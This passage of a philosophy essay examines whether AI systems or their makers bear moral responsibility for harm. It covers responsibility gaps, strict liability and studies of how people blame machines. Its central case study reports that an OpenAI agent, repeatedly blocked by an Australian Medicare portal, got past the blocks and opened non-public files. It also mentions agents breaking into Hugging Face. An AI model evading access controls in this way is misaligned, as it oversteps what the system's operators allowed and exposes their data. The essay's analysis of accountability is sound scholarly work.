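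Courtenage could reply that parents do not create a child to do a job, but a son whose parents had him only to run the family farm would still be responsible for poisoning a neighbour's well. A better reply is that most children meet teachers, friends and strangers whom their parents did not choose, and may come to despise what their parents admire. An upbringing as closed as JoJo's is rare. A language model falls somewhere between JoJo and most children. Millions of writers who had no plans for it produced its training text, but its developers then deliberately train it to have a certain character.

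Courtenage allows that a sufficiently weak design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible, but he does not say how weak it would have to be. His example is a robot whose only goal is to make people happy by being happy itself, and which must learn how to do so from the people it meets. Developers often fail to predict what their systems will do, but this alone does not make the systems responsible, just as a hypnotist who implanted the wrong desire by mistake would still have manipulated his victim.

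Another of Mele's cases tests whether having a designer is an excuse. In a deterministic universe, a goddess named Diana assembles a fertilised egg, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do a particular thing she wants done thirty years later. Ernie grows up, thinks clearly and does it. A second man has the same character and powers of reasoning but began life without Diana's help. Earlier causes fix what he does too, and he had no more control than Ernie over how he began. It is hard to see why only Ernie should have an excuse. Those who think determinism rules out responsibility will excuse both men, and others may excuse neither. In either case, Diana's intention seems to make no difference.

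### Evolution instead of design

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, agrees that designed systems are generally not responsible, but does not think this is true of every possible machine. In his view, a moral agent must have intentional states, respond adequately to moral reasons and be autonomous, but need not be conscious. He thinks artificial systems are not normally moral agents because they do not respond to moral reasons and act autonomously at the same time. A machine that defers to other people's moral judgments may do what moral reasons require, but it is not responsible because it relies on their judgment.

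He argues that some special kinds of design might produce an autonomous agent, but that evolution is more promising. He looks to artificial life, a field where researchers create simulated organisms. A program can copy itself with small random changes, and the versions that do best in their environment leave the most copies. After many generations, the surviving programs may have aims that nobody wrote into them.

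Programs can be evolved without a designer's plan, but someone still sets up the environment and so influences which ones survive, much as a breeder chooses which dogs will mate. Humans did not choose the fear and parental love that natural selection gave them. If a person can make such feelings her own by endorsing them after reflection, a machine might do the same with the values its designers gave it, without having to evolve.

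An evolved agent might also have much less in common with us. Gudmunsen sees this as an advantage because he hopes that artificial agents with their own values could expose prejudices that all humans share. But it conflicts with Pettit's requirement that a responsible agent make value judgments of a kind we share. A program that had evolved by competing for computer memory might care only about memory and be as indifferent to people as Harman's Martians. If it cheated a bank's customers, the cheating would be more clearly its own than a retrained model's praise for the bank's loans, but the bank would also have had a stronger reason not to install it.

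## Holding machines to standards without blaming them

If an evolved program cheats a bank's customers, the bank can switch the program off, repay the customers and find out who approved it without deciding whether the program deserves blame. A guide dog school similarly trains dogs to stop at kerbs and retires a dog that keeps leading its owner into traffic. The standard is strict because the owner's life depends on it, but nobody resents the dog. People can hold a software agent (a language model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) to equally strict standards, requiring it to stop when a website refuses it access and withdrawing it if it does not. Some philosophers think this leaves something out, because a serious harm seems to call for somebody to blame, and there may be no such person.

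### How a responsibility gap could arise

Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. He begins with ordinary machines, whose operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as its manual describes. If the brakes fail without warning, she is not responsible, because she had too little control over what happened. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold may do something nobody predicted while working exactly as its makers intended. Matthias argues that makers and operators are in principle unable to predict what such a machine will do, so they cannot be morally responsible or liable for it. He thinks society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

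In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who could be held responsible for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon. Suppose the weapon bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers built it to select its own targets, and may have warned the army that it could select the wrong ones. The commanding officer sent it into battle but did not choose this target. Sparrow thinks that the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to blame the programmers or the officer. That leaves the weapon, which nobody can punish because it cannot suffer. He finds a similar problem with child soldiers, who are too young to be fully responsible but whose commanders do not fully control them. Since he believes that an army fights justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

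Together, the two papers suggest this argument:

1. Nobody is responsible for an act that he or she could neither foresee nor control.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot foresee or control everything it does.
3. The machine is not responsible either, because nobody can fittingly blame or punish it.
4. So if such a machine does harm that nobody could foresee or control, nobody is responsible for that harm.

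The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* traces some of the horror people feel about military robots to the thought that there would be nobody to punish. Someone who believes a future machine could understand a reproach might reject the third premise for that machine. Most people who respond to the argument accept the premise and look for a responsible person.

### Answering for the decision to deploy

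One reply is that people can foresee a kind of harm even when they can't foresee a particular instance of it. A man who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground doesn't know whether it will bite a child, or which one, but he is responsible if it does. In the same way, an army that deploys a weapon that sometimes attacked the wrong target in tests cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody chose the particular victims. Matthias's second premise is true of particular acts, but his first is plausible only if it also concerns kinds of act.

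Sparrow could answer that responsibility for taking a risk is different from responsibility for a killing. The officer may have ordered thorough tests in which the weapon never made a mistake, and using it may have seemed likely to save civilian lives. If it then bombs the surrendering soldiers, it would be unfair to treat him as a murderer, because the risk he took was reasonable. Holding officers responsible for the risks they take therefore covers reckless and careless deployment, which is probably most of what people worry about, but leaves some harms for which nobody is at fault.

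*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that using autonomous systems does not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem. We already live with disasters that are no one's fault. If a bridge passes every inspection and then collapses in a storm of unprecedented force, people mourn the dead and build stronger bridges, but there may be no one to blame.

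The comparison fails if somebody benefits from the gap. A company that never tests its system will be surprised by what it does, and on Matthias's argument that surprise would count in the company's favour. To prevent this, we have to ask what the company could have found out with reasonable effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes Matthias's gap as growing as people's direct control shrinks. But a company that gives up control has usually chosen to, and can answer for that choice.

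### Liability without fault and responsibility in advance

The law can also make someone pay for certain kinds of harm even if he took every reasonable precaution. This is called strict liability. In 1868 the House of Lords held an English mill owner liable when water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless himself. In 2024 the European Union extended its rules on defective products to software. These rules require an injured person to show that the product was defective, but not that its maker was negligent.

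Strict liability answers Matthias's claim that makers cannot be *liable* for what they cannot predict. He might say it is unfair to make them pay, but whoever profits from a risky activity can usually insure against it more easily than a stranger can. Strict liability doesn't answer his claim about moral responsibility. The mill owner owed his neighbour money, but the neighbour had no reason to think him a worse man. For many victims the money matters more than blame, and a family that has to adapt its house for an injured child needs it whether or not anyone did wrong. Others would find the money inadequate without an admission of wrongdoing.

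Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a military conflict. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, which they call "blank check" responsibility. There are precedents in politics, where ministers sometimes resign over mistakes by officials they have never met.

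However, agreeing to take the blame does not make someone blameworthy. If a father volunteered to go to prison for his son's burglary, a court that accepted his offer would punish an innocent man. A general who signs the blank cheque is in a better position than the father, because he can refuse to sign until he has seen the tests. His promise gives him a duty and a strong motive to investigate the weapon properly. If he signs without investigating, he is at fault for that. If he has investigated carefully and something unforeseeable happens, he owes the victims' families an explanation and whatever amends he can make, but not remorse for a crime.

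### Vulnerability instead of control

In "Find the Gap" (2024), Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant argue that knowledge and control are the wrong things to worry about. Cognitive science suggests that people often don't know why they act as they do and have less control over their actions than they suppose, as with the Swedish participants who defended opinions they had never held. If imperfect knowledge and control ruled out responsibility, few people would be responsible for much. Some philosophers respond by justifying responsibility through its effects, since people who have to answer for their conduct become better at noticing reasons and acting on them. Vallor and Vierkant think this forward-looking approach could also guide how people develop and govern artificial systems.

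They do find a gap, but it concerns vulnerability. Suppose an official turns down a widow's claim for benefits. The widow depends on the decision, but the official is exposed too. She may have to face the widow and justify herself to a tribunal, and she may lie awake if she made a mistake. An automated system that refuses the claim has nothing at stake, so only the widow is vulnerable. This explains why people resent such refusals better than unpredictability does, because the widow may feel that nobody has faced her even when the system is perfectly predictable.

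A government can make the organisation behind the system vulnerable by fining it or calling its managers to a public hearing. That restores some of the balance, although a company that treats fines as a running cost is not much like an official who cannot sleep. Someone also has to decide which organisation to call to account. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the United Kingdom parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that large developers are too free to pass liability on to the often smaller organisations that use their systems. It thinks responsibility should lie with those best able to prevent harm.

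### An OpenAI agent and an Australian health portal

A case from 2026 shows how governments and companies handle these questions when the harm is small and the facts are mostly agreed. In June, a research team at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had an internal model search the internet for information on public medical spending. The search led the model to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the portal repeatedly blocked the model, which then got past the blocks and opened files that were not public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators had no evidence of harm to any individual. OpenAI's review found no sign that the model had opened patient records.

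Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and messages that the government released in November.

| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, enters the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident after a review of past runs |
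| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that the public uses to report security problems |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, read the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach |

Officials described the agent's conduct as they might describe a trespasser's. Albanese said that it "didn't accept no for an answer", though he added "if you like", apparently to show that he wasn't speaking literally. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that his deputy, Richard Marles, described it as choosing to "scale the fence". Both also said that the access was unauthorised, but nobody called the agent to give evidence or suggested that it should be sorry. Judging the access unauthorised requires no theory about the agent's mind, only a comparison of what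 it did with what the portal's operators allowed.

Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had taken far too long to tell the government and had then written to a public mailbox. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney without Altman (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Kwon apologised and described new internal measures, according to White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

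OpenAI admitted the act but denied any bad intention, saying that its models "took actions we did not intend" in a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At the inquiry, the company conceded that its initial responses "fell short", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic also told parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both companies acknowledged that reporting was then voluntary.

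On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. It promised mandatory reporting of incidents, independent tests of models and a regulator that could impose large penalties. No prosecution followed. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The parliamentary committee's final report added 46 recommendations. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary, these had not changed any law by early December. The government planned to introduce its bill in 2027.

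### Whether the case contains a gap

Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the breach, and the public evidence does not show that anyone expected it. To that extent it resembles the cases Matthias had in mind. The delay in disclosing it is different, because people at OpenAI knew about the breach by 12 August and waited four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. The agent had no part in that decision. Much of Albanese's criticism concerned this delay, and OpenAI can be held responsible for it like any other organisation that hides or neglects bad news.

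People also decided to run an agent without the usual safeguards and connect it to the internet. Whether they were at fault depends on what they could have foreseen in June. They could not have taken warning from the break-in at Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data, because OpenAI agents carried it out in July. OpenAI began the review that uncovered the Medicare breach after that attack. Any developer that ran a similar agent with similar freedom a year later would find it much harder to claim surprise.

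The review's proposed "failure to prevent" offence fits this analysis. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reports that a company would commit the offence if its model did harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to stop that. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone foresaw the particular act. Unlike strict liability, the offence would allow a company to defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. Since 2011, British law has similarly made it an offence for a company to fail to prevent bribery on its behalf, unless it had adequate procedures against it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The comparison with a gun is apt because someone who points a gun at a friend without checking it is to blame even if he sincerely believed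 it was empty.

The committee also wanted to stop regulators from penalizing companies on the basis of the companies' own mandatory reports of possible breaches, though regulators could still investigate independently. Airlines and hospitals have similar schemes, because staff who expect punishment tend to keep quiet about near misses. Under such a scheme, a government gives up some chances to punish in order to find out what went wrong. That would make no sense if the only purpose of responsibility were to give wrongdoers what they deserve.

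Australia's own agencies also faced scrutiny. OpenAI's email went unread for a day and a half, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the breach. Weak security does not excuse an intrusion, but the agencies may still have been careless with other people's data. According to OpenAI, the information the agent accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and Marles called the impact relatively minor. If the portal had held medical records, an apology from a strategy officer would not have satisfied the thousands of people affected by the same conduct.

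### Whether to build moral skills into machines

In "Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents" (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued against trying to prevent such incidents by making agents that recognise for themselves when they are going too far. By an artificial moral agent they mean a robot that can reason morally. They examined the usual reasons for building one, including that it would prevent harm, earn the public's trust, stop people from using machines immorally, reason better than people do and teach us about our own morality. They found none of them good enough and argued that nobody should develop such machines for sale until someone offers a better reason.

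They reply that preventing harm is a matter of safety, and that engineers have made lifts, saws and aeroplanes safer for generations without giving them moral views. On this approach, OpenAI needed a more secure enclosure for its agent, with a short list of websites it could use, rather than an agent with better values. A secure enclosure is also easier to check than an agent's character, and it leaves no doubt about who is responsible if it fails.

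Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied in "Making Moral Machines" (2021) that machines which take part in people's social lives will need moral skills, and that all things considered there are strong reasons to continue developing them responsibly. They also object to arguing for or against artificial moral agents in general, and think it is more useful to ask which kind of agent is appropriate for which setting and purpose.

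Language models support Formosa and Ryan on the first point, since nobody can list in advance all the websites, people and requests that a general assistant will meet. Even an agent confined to approved websites may find a page that asks visitors not to copy personal details, or a form meant only for bereaved relatives. It has to recognise that these limits matter even though nothing stops it from ignoring them. Restricting an agent enough to prevent every mistake would leave it unable to do most of the work people want it to do.

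Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right, however, that moral skills are a poor substitute for safety. A bank trains its clerks to be honest and also locks the vault. A developer that removed the lock because its agent did well on an ethics test would be risking other people's money on evidence that nobody yet considers conclusive. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also worried that giving machines moral skills would lead to disputes about whether the machines themselves are responsible. Formosa and Ryan's more specific questions help with this. An agent that can recognise a refusal is useful in a hospital office even if everybody agrees that only the hospital and the developer are responsible for its mistakes.

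### Whether people blame machines

Some psychologists have studied how people respond when a machine causes harm. Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012) had 40 students each spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. At the end of a game, the robot wrongly announced that the student had not done well enough to win a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. On average, they thought it less accountable than a person would be, but more accountable than a vending machine.

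Bertram Malle and colleagues (2015) compared judgments of a robot and a human in two online experiments with 316 participants. The participants read about a human or a robot who could sacrifice one person to save several others. They expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice the one person, and they blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so.

Other studies found less blame for machines. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge fatal accidents involving cars that a human and a machine controlled together. If only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. In eight experiments on discrimination against women in hiring, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2023) found that people felt less outrage when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, mainly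 because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less likely to find the company legally liable. This supports Johnson's fear that machines will hide the people behind them, although in these experiments it happened because people saw the algorithm as a mere tool, not because they saw it as a moral agent.

None of these results settles whether blaming a machine is fitting. A hidden operator was controlling Robovie, so the students who blamed the robot were blaming something like a puppet. Some participants who give a machine 4 out of 7 for blame may mean only that it caused the harm. A whole community can also blame something that isn't responsible, as when a court in the Norman town of Falaise had a sow executed in 1386 for killing a child.

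In two studies with more than 3,000 participants, Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2021) found that people wanted to punish automated agents for harm but did not attribute to them the mental states that normally justify punishment. Nor did participants believe that punishment would deter the agents or give them what they deserved. The philosopher John Danaher warned in 2016 of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for harm by a robot but can find no suitable target. If the desire is strong enough, they may target a junior engineer because she was the last person to work on the program. The experiments are useful for predicting such mistakes, but showing that blame is fitting would require showing that the machine meets the conditions for it, such as understanding the complaint.

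### What each response requires

People can respond to a harmful machine in several ways, each of which assumes something different about the machine. Floridi and Sanders's three grades of censure, for example, all correct or restrict the machine, which does not require it to understand anything. Another response is to seek an explanation. Engineers can explain why an agent got past a block, as they can explain why a bridge fell, without requiring anything of the agent, but asking the agent for its own reasons assumes that it has some and can report them accurately. Tigard's point that some kinds of responsibility can carry over to machines without the others applies here too, since a system that fails the last requirement in the table may still meet the first three.

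| Response | What it presupposes in its target | Current language models | The company behind the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Conduct that people can compare with a standard | Yes | Yes |
| Correction | Behaviour that someone can change | Yes, through new instructions or training | Yes, through new rules, staff or laws |
| Restriction | Activity that someone can limit or stop | Yes | Yes |
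| Compensation | Money or insurance, and a duty to pay; under strict liability, no fault | No, so a person or organisation must pay | Yes |
| Explanation | For its own reasons, an ability to report what actually led to the act | In part, since the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the act | Yes, if its staff kept records and tell the truth |
| Blame | An ability to understand a moral demand and to recognise an act as its own; on some views, also feelings such as guilt | Disputed, with little evidence of lasting commitments and none that is good for remorse | Yes, if List and Pettit are right about companies; otherwise only the people in it |
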